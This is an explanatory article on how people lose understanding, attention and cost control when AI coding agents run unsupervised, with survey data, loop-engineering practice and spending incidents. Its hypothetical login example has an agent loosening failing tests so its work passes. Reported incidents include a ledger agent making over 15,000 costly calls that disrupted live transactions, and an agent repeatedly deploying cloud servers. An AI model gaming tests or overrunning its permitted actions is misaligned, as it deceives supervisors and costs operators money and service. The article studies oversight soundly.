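# How people lose understanding, attention and control of spending when AI agents work unsupervised

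## What unattended agents do and what is left to people

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits for the next question, an agent acts, reads the result and acts again, sometimes for hours. An unattended run is a stretch of this work in which no one follows the individual steps. The supervisor is the person responsible for the result, whether or not they watch the run.

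Software developers have adopted this way of working more than anyone else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions between people and agents and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls agents made through its public programming interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Most of the evidence on supervising agents therefore comes from programming, as does the example that follows.

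### One run, from goal to pull request

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a web shop's login code fails some of its automated tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as intended. A programmer gives an AI agent the goal that every login test should pass and the style checker should report no problems, then goes to lunch while it works.

The agent software sends the model her goal, a list of the available tools and any notes on the project. Together these form the model's context, the text it reads at each step. The model replies with a short plan and a request to run the tests. The software runs them and adds the model's reply and the test output to the context. The model rereads the whole context, asks to open the file where the error arose, proposes an edit and asks to run the tests again. Two tests still fail, so it tries something else. Providers bill for all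 the text the model reads and writes, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Because the context grows with every step, a long run with many failed attempts can be expensive even if it changes only a few lines of code.

Some actions need consent. If the next step would install a package or delete a folder, the software can halt and show a permission prompt, a question asking the supervisor to allow that one action. With the programmer at lunch the run stalls there, unless she allowed such actions beforehand. (People who answer a great many of these prompts may stop reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue.)

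Eventually the model stops calling tools and outputs a message that it has finished. That message may be wrong, so many programmers put the agent inside an agent loop, a program that keeps giving it its next step or task until a stopping condition holds. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher (2026) described a pattern he kept seeing, in which a machine takes a task from a queue, attempts it and stops, and the surrounding program then determines whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the program can continue the session, start a new one with altered context or send the task to another machine.

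When the stopping condition is met, the agent submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes to be reviewed before anyone merges it into the program. The programmer comes back to eleven changed files and a summary. All the tests pass and her condition is met, but both would also be true if the agent had loosened the two tests that kept failing and left the login code broken. She has to read the changes to find out whether it did. She also missed the failed attempts, from which a person fixing the bug by hand would have learned how the login code works.

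Real runs can be much harder than this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested settings one by one, isolated one obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. Anthropic chose this example and sells Claude, so the case doesn't show how runs usually go, but it does give an idea of how much investigation a supervisor can now skip.

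### From writing the work to answering for it

The programmer in the example wrote one sentence, perhaps answered one prompt, and read a pull request. If customers cannot log in tomorrow, she will have to explain why. Specifying, approving, reviewing and answering for the result were always part of a senior engineer's job, but with agents they can become nearly all of it.

In *How AI Is Taking Away Your Ability to Do Your Own Work*, Alberto says that AI shifts people from generating work to evaluating it. People who build something have to work out what to build and how its parts connect, while those who evaluate it ask only whether it meets the requirements, and so rely on the AI's picture of the problem. In his own research, an agent could gather 500 pages of good material in minutes, but he then had no idea what to do with them, because the connections he needed used to come to him while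 searching. This is one writer's introspection, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to code.

The supervisor also has more than one run to oversee. In *Practical Loop Engineering* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani reports having five to ten agents at work at once. He fully delegates some tasks, provided the stopping conditions and constraints are very clear to him, and closely reviews the code for other tasks.

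### Loop engineering

Writing the prompts is the next piece of work to leave the person's hands. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told a company conference that he no longer prompts Claude and writes loops that do so. Peter Steinberger, creator of the agent OpenClaw, soon urged others to follow, and the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer traces the fashion for the term "loop engineering" to these two statements. Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, published that June, defined it as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent: you design a system that does the prompting. Such a system, on Osmani's account, needs the following parts:

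- a schedule that starts runs which look for work, such as failed builds and open bug reports;
- a separate working copy of the code for each agent, so that two agents cannot overwrite each other's files;
- written project knowledge, since an agent otherwise fills the gaps with confident guesses;
- connections to the team's other tools, such as its issue tracker and chat;
- different agents for writing and for checking;
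- a file or task board that records what is done and what comes next, because the model keeps nothing between runs.

Osmani's own loop starts every morning. It reads yesterday's test failures, the open issues and the recent changes, and writes down what it finds. For each finding worth pursuing, one agent drafts a fix and a second reviews the draft against the project's written rules and existing tests. The loop then opens the pull request and updates the ticket. It sends whatever it cannot handle to an inbox for him. Osmani designed the loop once and does not prompt any of the steps.

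Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both offer these parts ready-made, along with a command that keeps an agent working until a written condition is met. In Claude Code, a separate small model checks the condition after every turn, so the agent that wrote the code does not judge its own work. Osmani considers this separation the most useful structural feature of a loop. He writes that even so, "done" remains "a claim and not a proof", and that nobody is watching when an unattended loop makes mistakes.

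The first risk he names is unverified results. The second is comprehension debt, also called cognitive debt, which is the gap between how a system works and what the people responsible for it understand. This gap widens as the loop ships code they did not write. The third is cognitive surrender, in which people adopt the AI's answer without forming their own judgment. He also warns about token costs, which vary greatly with how the agents are used and rise with every additional checking agent.

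Osmani describes his experience and offers no measurements. But even though he recommends loops, he says his product's quality would suffer if he stopped reviewing the code himself or relied on loops alone to fix it. He adds that two people can build the same loop and get opposite results, because one uses it to move faster on work they understand and the other uses it to avoid understanding the work. If he is right, inspecting a loop's design will not show whether its owner still understands the code.

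### Bainbridge's ironies

The problem is older than AI agents. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and operators often get little support for doing them. Operators must monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

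Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without use. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore have become a novice again, yet will have to step in when something is wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. People recall knowledge well only if they use it often, and they build it only by acting and seeing the effects, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

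An operator also needs a sense of what the process is currently doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense, but an operator who has to take over suddenly must make decisions without it.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. A more basic problem is that the operator must check the decisions of a computer that the company installed because it decides better or faster than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since a person whose judgment was not good enough to make the decisions has no clear basis for overruling them.

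She concluded that automation leaves people a job that only someone in active control could do well, and that the most successful systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She based her argument on other people's studies and ran no experiment for the paper. Some steps in the argument, such as the half-hour limit, have firmer support than her worry about future operators.

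### What carries over to AI agents

Several writers, including Alberto and Uwe Friedrichsen in *AI and the ironies of automation*, have applied Bainbridge's work on automation to agents. Much of it fits closely. Osmani's inbox collects what the loop could not handle, so he gets the hard cases without the easy ones that used to come with them. Anthropic quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months. That person presumably learned to program by hand and can draw on that skill for a while, but people who begin their careers with agents may not have it to draw on.

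Monitoring at scale also relies on automatic alarms, as Bainbridge expected. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Software checks every action before it takes effect. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. No staff could read the rest, so people depend on software to pick the right 50.

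Other parts of Bainbridge's argument apply less well to unattended agents. Her operators had to respond while the process kept running, whereas a supervisor can leave a pull request until Monday or throw it away. She wrote that a system should shut itself down where that is simple and cheap, and that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. But when an agent works directly on a live system, as in the case of the crashing training jobs, the supervisor can no longer wait or throw the work away.

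Her "impossible task" also depends on the machine deciding better than the person monitoring it. Anthropic itself still considers people better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust, so a supervisor who rejects an agent's work may well be right.

The largest difference is that an agent can explain what it did and check what another agent did, which no automatic plant controller could do in 1983. It is uncertain how much this helps. Bainbridge considered computers that advise the operator, and objected that a person following advice gets no practice in thinking. Drawing on research on memory, she also wondered how much people learn from information presented so well that they can take it in without effort. People might likewise learn little from an agent's clear explanation, and the explanation might also be wrong.

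Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. That is a real gain for a check that takes little human time, but the review would still have missed about two thirds. The company also presents the bugs as mistakes that its engineers had missed, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Claude catches errors made by agents built on the same model.

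### How much work people now delegate

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company's later stock-market filing puts Claude's share of code contributions at more than 90% for September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a contribution, so the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

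Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company derived the estimate from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such estimates and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company from August to October and concluded that its researchers use the models mainly as assistants, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

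### Three separate losses

A person supervising agents can lose understanding, attention or both. Understanding is knowing how the system works and why it was built that way. It can fade while everything runs well, and the supervisor may notice only when something goes wrong. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Attention is taking in the prompt, change or alarm in front of you. Even someone who knows a system thoroughly can lose attention late in the afternoon and approve a bad change.

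Control of spending means deciding what a run may cost and being able to stop it at that limit. The sums can be large. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, passed its monthly personnel expenses (without stock compensation) in April 2026. Anthropic makes the model and chose to use it that much, but a team whose loop retries a hopeless task all night is spending money it never decided to spend.

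Each loss can lead to the others. When nobody reads the changes, people understand less of the code. A supervisor who no longer understands the code takes longer to review each change, which leaves less attention for the next one. They also can't easily tell whether a run is making progress or just wasting tokens. Spending more produces more output to review, while cutting the budget may remove the checking agent that caught some of the errors.

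Suppose the agent in the login example loosened the tests, and the programmer merges the eleven files after reading only the summary. A month later, customers cannot log in. She does not know the new code, so she gives another agent an open-ended instruction to find the fault, and she sets no limit because the shop is losing sales. She receives a second pull request that she is even less able to judge.

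## Choosing which work to leave unattended

The programmer in the login example first decided to leave the code to an agent instead of fixing it by hand or following the agent step by step. Whether that was sensible depends on whether she can undo an error, whether she can check the result easily, how much harm a failure would do, and whether anyone will have to understand the result later.

### Four properties of a task

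Programmers can undo most mistakes in code because version control keeps earlier states of every file, and discarding an unmerged pull request loses only the work from that run. An email to a customer can't be taken back. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public API appeared to be irreversible. The risk of a particular run, however, depends on what the agent can access. An agent that answers customers does something irreversible with every reply, while one that can't reach email or live data can do almost nothing irreversible. A supervisor can therefore make a task safer to leave unattended by taking away some of the agent's access.

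Some work takes much less effort to check than to do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes software as unusually easy to inspect, since version control shows exactly what changed and tests act as a partial specification. The specification is partial because tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take far more effort, as nobody can run it to see if it works.

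An error that is easy to undo can still be expensive. The web shop can restore its old login code in a minute, but it can't recover the sales it lost overnight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a harm scale on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. An agent might do any of these with a single command, so a short, easy task isn't necessarily safe.

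When choosing work to leave unattended, people most easily overlook whether someone will need to understand it later. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked developers to choose between two styles of work. Dividing the labour cleanly frees the developer while the agent works, but the developer then has to judge the result. Working closely with the agent takes continuous attention but leaves the developer with a good grasp of what they built. An unattended run is the extreme case of dividing the labour. The developer's weaker grasp of the code does no harm in a prototype that will soon be deleted, but it matters in login code, unless agents will do all the maintenance too, as some programmers argue.

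The four properties often conflict. The login fix was easy to undo before the merge and fairly easy to check, but a failure would be serious and someone would have to maintain the code. The programmer could have split the job, letting the agent look for the cause while she was at lunch and staying at her desk while it made the edits.

### What developers hand over

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked when they work without one. The most common answer, given by 59%, was when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the work itself. 51% said they work alone when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, so many developers do consider understanding when they choose, at least when a survey offers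 it as an option.

The respondents also rated how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, on a scale from 1 to 5. For testing, 53% chose a 4 or 5, and for documentation 51% did, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. However, the activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. The rest may reflect how each person varies between activities, as well as measurement error. Two colleagues may therefore leave very different amounts of the same task unattended.

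The 171 agent users surveyed by Ververs and colleagues agreed more about who should decide. Of these, 86% said that a person should wholly or mainly make the final judgment that a change is ready to ship, and 83% said the same about deciding what a task must achieve. But 84% would leave throwaway prototypes wholly or mainly to the agent, and 78% would do the same with mechanical clean-up. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from Germany, so the percentages are rough.

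Experienced developers gave similar answers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). They considered agents suitable for straightforward work with a well-defined plan, such as tests, documentation and simple debugging, but generally unsuitable for complex logic, high-stakes tasks and security-critical code. Agents have since become much better at complex logic. The reluctance to give them high-stakes work is less outdated because it depends on the consequences of a mistake.

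Osmani sorts his tasks in much the same way. He is happy to delegate the documentation for a feature he has already implemented, or a check that the tests cover enough of the code. He watches closely when a problem is complex, even if he thinks he has specified it well. He does the same when the work involves authentication, security or finance, or gives the agent access to a sensitive system. He doesn't use loops for goals like "keep going until this UI design is good", because no one has defined what good means.

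He also describes asking an agent to find features that competitors had and his project lacked, and to draft changes that would add them. He read the agent's research and almost published the drafts without reading them. When he did read them, he decided that the changes would complicate the product for little benefit. Every draft might have worked as intended, but no test would have shown that the changes were a bad idea.

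Tests appear on nearly every list of safe work to delegate, presumably because a bad test never reaches a customer. But tests also make other unattended work easy to check, and that advantage is lost if the agent can loosen them, as in the login example. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that some treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

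### Stakes, time, interest and confidence

Supervisors also have to decide how closely to check each result, and they don't always notice that they are deciding. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it carefully. How closely the interviewees checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said that when rushing they just needed to get the work done, even at lower quality. Another said they would never use AI output directly in high-value work. Some checked less on purpose, while others realised they had done so only when something went wrong. One of these found that the AI had cited an article that did not exist.

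Checking more carefully when the stakes are higher is sensible, since it puts effort where an error would do the most harm. Being short of time or bored by a task also changes how much people check, but it doesn't make errors rarer. People may also adjust to the stakes less than they say they do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action in the questionnaire, though the survey cannot show why.

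Confidence is also a poor guide, judging by the experiment that Dissanayake and colleagues ran after the interviews. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

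Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants did more than run the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they often reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work, which might never expose the problem. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and testing a charge together with an equal refund would reveal this.

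The success rate was 75% for the refund task but only 8% for a scheduling task in which the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Average confidence was above 4 in both. So people may feel sure of a result without knowing whether they have checked the part that matters. These were small laboratory tasks with planted errors, and one participant said they felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort, so people may do better in their own projects.

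### Do experienced users supervise better or watch less?

Anthropic measured how people's habits change as they use Claude Code more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts.)

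Turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median turn was about 45 seconds, so most of this data describes people at their keyboards, and only a small share resembles the programmer's lunch break.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. The Decoder was more sceptical, noting that even these users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That is weak evidence of neglect, since a 45-second turn often gives them no reason to interrupt.

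The rise in interruptions is also weak evidence of vigilance. Someone who has switched off permission prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, and that the default settings of the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action individually. It also reports the two rates separately, so we can't tell whether people interrupt in the same sessions that they auto-approve. The auto-approval data covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been unusual from the start.

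Results would be a better test of supervisors' skill than habits. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models and the product improved over the same months, so the supervisors may have contributed little to these changes.

For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic had Claude read about 400,000 coding sessions and rate how well each user understood the task. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Novices' sessions reached "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests or committed code, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still reached verified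 success.

In this data, longer stretches of agent work go with better results. But the ratings measure knowledge of the task, not experience with the tool. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce. The measure of success can also miss silent defects, because code that contains them can still pass its tests and count as verified.

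Dissanayake and colleagues tested silent defects, and their results also suggest that knowledge of the task helps. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Wu and colleagues found no sign, in 110 comparisons, that developers who grant more autonomy make up for it with more safeguards.

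This suggests that people who know a task well can leave more of it to an agent. There is much less reason to think that long experience with agents justifies doing so, yet auto-approval rises with that experience.

Claude Code's defaults have also changed since the study. In August 2026, Anthropic began opening new sessions on its individual and team plans in a mode where software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. New users therefore start without routine requests for approval, however well they know the task. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

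### A break-even calculation in hours

A supervisor can combine these considerations in a rough estimate of working time. In this example with invented numbers, a task takes 6 hours by hand. With an agent, it takes half an hour to specify and an hour to review. There is a 10% chance that the result fails and needs a 12-hour repair, and a 30% chance that someone later loses 5 hours because nobody understands the code.

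| Cost of using the agent | Calculation | Expected hours |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | | 0.5 |
| Reviewing the result | | 1.0 |
| Repairing a failure | 10% × 12 | 1.2 |
| Extra work later, for lack of understanding | 30% × 5 | 1.5 |
| Total | | 4.2 |

The expected gain is 6 − 4.2 = 1.8 hours. Each additional percentage point in the failure rate reduces the gain by 0.12 hours, so it falls to zero at a failure rate of 25%.

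People tend to leave out the last loss of time in the table, because it comes weeks later and may fall on a colleague. Without it, the gain looks like 3.3 hours and the break-even failure rate like 37.5%. At a true failure rate of 30%, someone who forgot this loss would expect to save almost an hour but would actually lose more than half an hour. Half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues admitted that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. They save time now but probably haven't estimated how much they will lose later.

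Review time is also easy to underestimate. If the agent returns a large change that takes 3 hours to read properly, the gain of 1.8 hours becomes a loss of 0.2 hours. Skipping the review may not save time either. In this example, an hour of review saves more time than it takes if it lowers the chance of a 12-hour repair by more than about 8 percentage points.

The example understates the agent's advantage by assuming that work done by hand never fails or confuses anyone. If the handmade version had a 5% chance of needing the same 12-hour repair, the agent's advantage would grow to 2.4 hours. However, the table also omits the price of the tokens and the practice that the programmer misses, both of which count against the agent.

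The failure rate is the hardest number to estimate. Supervisors can't remember defects they never noticed, so a rate based on their memory of earlier runs will be too low. Checking a sample of finished work much more thoroughly than usual would give a better estimate. Even then, an expected value in hours suits only work that a team does often and whose failures waste only time. If a mistake could expose customers' passwords, it makes more sense to remove the agent's access to them than to estimate the harm of a leak in hours.

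## Setting a spending limit and keeping to it

Token costs can make an otherwise worthwhile run not worth the money. They hardly matter for a short run, but they grow faster than the number of steps, and the supervisor often learns the total only after the run ends.

### Why doubling the steps more than triples the cost

As in the login example, the model rereads its whole context at every step. Suppose the context starts at c tokens and grows by d tokens per step. The first step reads c tokens, the second c + d, and the third c + 2d. Over n steps, the model reads:

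total input = n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the second grows roughly with the square of that number, so it makes up most of the total in a long run. If c is 20,000 and d is 2,000, a run of 100 steps reads 11.9 million tokens and a run of 200 steps reads 43.8 million, 3.7 times as many.

Providers reduce this cost by caching. They store the results of processing a text and charge much less when the model reads the same text again. The costs below assume $3 per million tokens for new input and a tenth of that for cached input. Prices differ between models and change often, but the discount is realistic. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) breaks down the cost of runs with the model Kimi K3, and its figures imply about the same ratio.

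| | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens read, without trimming | 11.9 million | 43.8 million |
| Input cost without caching | $35.70 | $131.40 |
| Input cost with caching | $4.16 | $14.27 |
| Input cost with caching and a summary after step 100 | – | about $8.50 |

Caching takes almost 90% off both bills, but the longer run still costs 3.4 times as much as the shorter one. Trimming the context slows that growth. In the last row, after step 100, the software replaces the history with a 5,000-token summary, so the agent has less to reread in later steps. The summary may leave out something the agent needs to know, such as that a fix has already failed, and the agent may then try it again. Trimming too often can also waste money, because a cache works only while the beginning of the text stays the same.

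The table leaves out the model's output, which costs more per token but grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Output's share of the bill varies. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that rereading cached text was the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every phase of the work, even though an output token cost about 80 times as much as a cached one. For Kimi K3, output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, and Smékal concludes that shortening the input saves less than reducing the number of steps. But rereading cached text accounted for about 35% of his costs, so shortening the input could also have saved some money.

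### How much the cost varies between runs

Even with a good formula, the supervisor doesn't know how many steps the agent will take. Bai and colleagues gave 500 coding tasks to agents built on eight models and ran each task four times per model. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another of the same task.

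Using more tokens did little for accuracy, which rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files over and over. Models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them could solve than on the 230 that all of them solved. A supervisor who sees only the bill can't tell whether an agent is stuck or making progress on a hard problem.

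It is also hard for people to guess the cost beforehand. Experts estimated how long tasks would take a programmer, but 6.7% of the tasks they put at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they put at over an hour. The models were also poor at estimating their own token use. Their estimates correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, and every model tended to guess too low. These models are now at least a generation old, so newer ones may estimate better.

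Smékal's study is more recent and covers fewer tasks in more depth. He wrote 12 descriptions of each of five coding tasks and ran every description 15 times at each of three thinking settings, for 2,700 runs. Repeated runs typically varied by a factor of 1.34, which means that about two thirds of them should cost between three quarters and four thirds of the usual amount. At that spread, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. This fits the typical result in the larger study, although it sounds much steadier than a 30-fold difference.

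The supervisor's choices affected cost more than chance did. Raising the thinking setting from low to maximum increased the average cost of a run from $0.12 to $0.56. Cutting a full task description to a short statement of what the user needs raised the cost by about 30% on average, though the increase was 13% on one task and 115% on another. The average is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 5% to 59%.

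A trial run helps a supervisor estimate what a task will cost. Smékal's predictions for a new task were typically off by 161% when he used only the results from other tasks. One trial run costing 11 cents reduced the typical error to 36%. He had to multiply the predictions by 1.9 to cover the average cost in 90% of the settings, and a single run can still cost more than the average. A supervisor who wants to allow for both might set the limit at about three times the estimate, but this is a rough rule because it comes from five tasks and one model.

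Setting the limit too low also wastes money. Smékal first stopped every run after 60 steps, which cut off 112 of them. When he reran them with a limit of 120 steps, 108 finished successfully. The low limit had mostly cut off runs with sparse descriptions, because these take more steps.

A limit should therefore pause the run and keep its state, if the software allows this. Suppose a limit stops the agent in the example after 100 of the 120 steps it needed. Starting over would cost $5.70 in input, while resuming for the last 20 steps would cost about $2, even if the cache has expired.

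### Runaways

A run that costs twice the estimate is ordinary variation. In a runaway, an agent spends far more than anyone expected within hours or days, often by repeating the same action. Spending can also drift upwards over months without any single run looking wrong, and catching that requires different limits from those that stop a runaway.

An agent at an unnamed financial services company ran up a bill of about $50,000 in less than an hour, with no attacker involved. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells the case from Help Net Security's coverage of a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. The agent's job was to resolve anomalies in an accounting ledger, and it was allowed to read and change the company's billing databases. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent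 kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services and disrupting live transactions.

That comes to more than four calls a second, at an average of over $3 each. Churchill doesn't explain why the calls were so expensive, and because the company is anonymous, outsiders can't check the story. The agent responded to errors by trying again, and it had no rule for when to stop.

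Lan Tian (2026), a participant in the network DN42, describes the second case in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. Hobbyists use DN42 to practise the technology that runs the internet. On 9 May 2026, an account presenting itself as an AI agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could create an index of the network. It said its user had given it a key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. Other participants had fun with the agent, and some tried to keep it busy with traps called tarpits. The operator shut it down after about 24 hours and reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30.

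Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for agents, adds that the operator later said AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator said the agent had kept deploying the same template, creating another set of servers and related services each time. The operator noticed when several charges appeared on a credit card. Both amounts come from the operator, who was asking for donations at the time, so they are less certain than the public exchanges with the agent.

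Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, told Lichtenberg (2026, *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*) that he had set up a prepaid balance for his coding sessions that refilled itself by $1,000 whenever it ran out. While at dinner, he looked at his usage dashboard and found that one weekend's coding had cost $1,000. Many of his employees need approval to exceed their spending limits, but he has no limit.

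Jenkins blames much of the waste on the agent's mistakes, but he also describes approving one suggestion after another until he ended up with something he didn't want. He was giving instructions from his phone, so the work was less unattended than in the other two cases. Still, a prepaid balance normally stops the work when the money runs out, and the automatic refill had removed that limit.

### Drift at Uber

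Uber's spending rose without any such accident. The company encouraged employees to use AI coding tools, and an internal leaderboard ranked teams by their use of the tools, according to Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*. Other companies also tracked employees' token use, to find out who was using agents most innovatively, according to Fortune (2026). People called the practice "tokenmaxxing". But tokens measure what work costs, so a leaderboard based on them rewards employees even when their agents waste tokens, for example by rereading the same file all night.

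Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. In May, its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said that more might be getting shipped, but that he found it very hard to connect the usage figures with, say, 25% more useful features for customers. Earlier that month, Uber's chief executive had said that autonomous agents built about 10% of the company's committed code. That figure measures how much the agents produced but doesn't show what it was worth.

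Uber then disclosed a cap. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported on 2 June that each employee may spend up to $1,500 a month on tokens for each AI coding tool. Spending on one tool doesn't reduce the allowance for another, and the limit applies only to agentic coding software.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) considered this a sensible response. He calculated that an engineer using two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the $330,000 median compensation of Uber's software engineers in the United States. The overrun did not surprise him, because Uber would have set its budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. If so, part of the problem was a bad forecast, and the spending itself may have been reasonable, though Uber could not easily tell without a measure of what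 the work was worth.

In August, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said in a post on X that four times as many employees now used frontier AI tools and that the cost per token had come down (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months, Uber CTO*). Uber had improved its caching, changed its default model setting, tested new models for efficiency and let engineers see their usage and costs per hour.

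Naga wrote that this had happened "not because we've restricted access", although a spokesperson had confirmed the monthly cap two months earlier. He didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before. If the new users used as many tokens as the old ones, the cost per token would have to fall by 75% just to keep the total bill the same. So his post doesn't show whether Uber is spending less, and he didn't answer Macdonald's question about the return.

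### What each control misses

A spending cap stops the agent when spending reaches a limit, while an alert only notifies people. Companies can also stop agents that repeat themselves, or give people a cheaper model unless they ask for a better one. Each of these controls helps with only some kinds of overspending.

| Control | Works best against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Drift | A runaway that is over before anyone reads the message |
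| Cap per run | Runaways | Many runs that each stay under the limit |
| Cap per person | Drift | A single run that uses up the month's allowance |
| Loop breaker | Repeated failures | Waste in which every step looks a little different |
| Cheaper default model | Routine work on expensive models | Extra steps that a weaker model needs |

**Alerts** can arrive late as well as go unread. According to the AWS documentation Kelly quotes, budget information updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. At the ledger agent's rate of spending, an eight-hour delay would have cost $400,000. AWS can also automatically block new resources once spending reaches a threshold, but this depends on the same delayed data. Alerts work better for a company like Uber, where finding out a day late makes little difference.

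**A cap per run** stops an agent sooner if the software checks it before each paid call. With a cap of $500, the ledger agent would have stopped after about 150 calls. Churchill recommends such a check and a rule that an agent must stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve. The software has to reserve the highest possible cost before each call, because no one knows how much text the model will write. Agents that share a budget also need a shared count of spending, or each could spend the same last few dollars.

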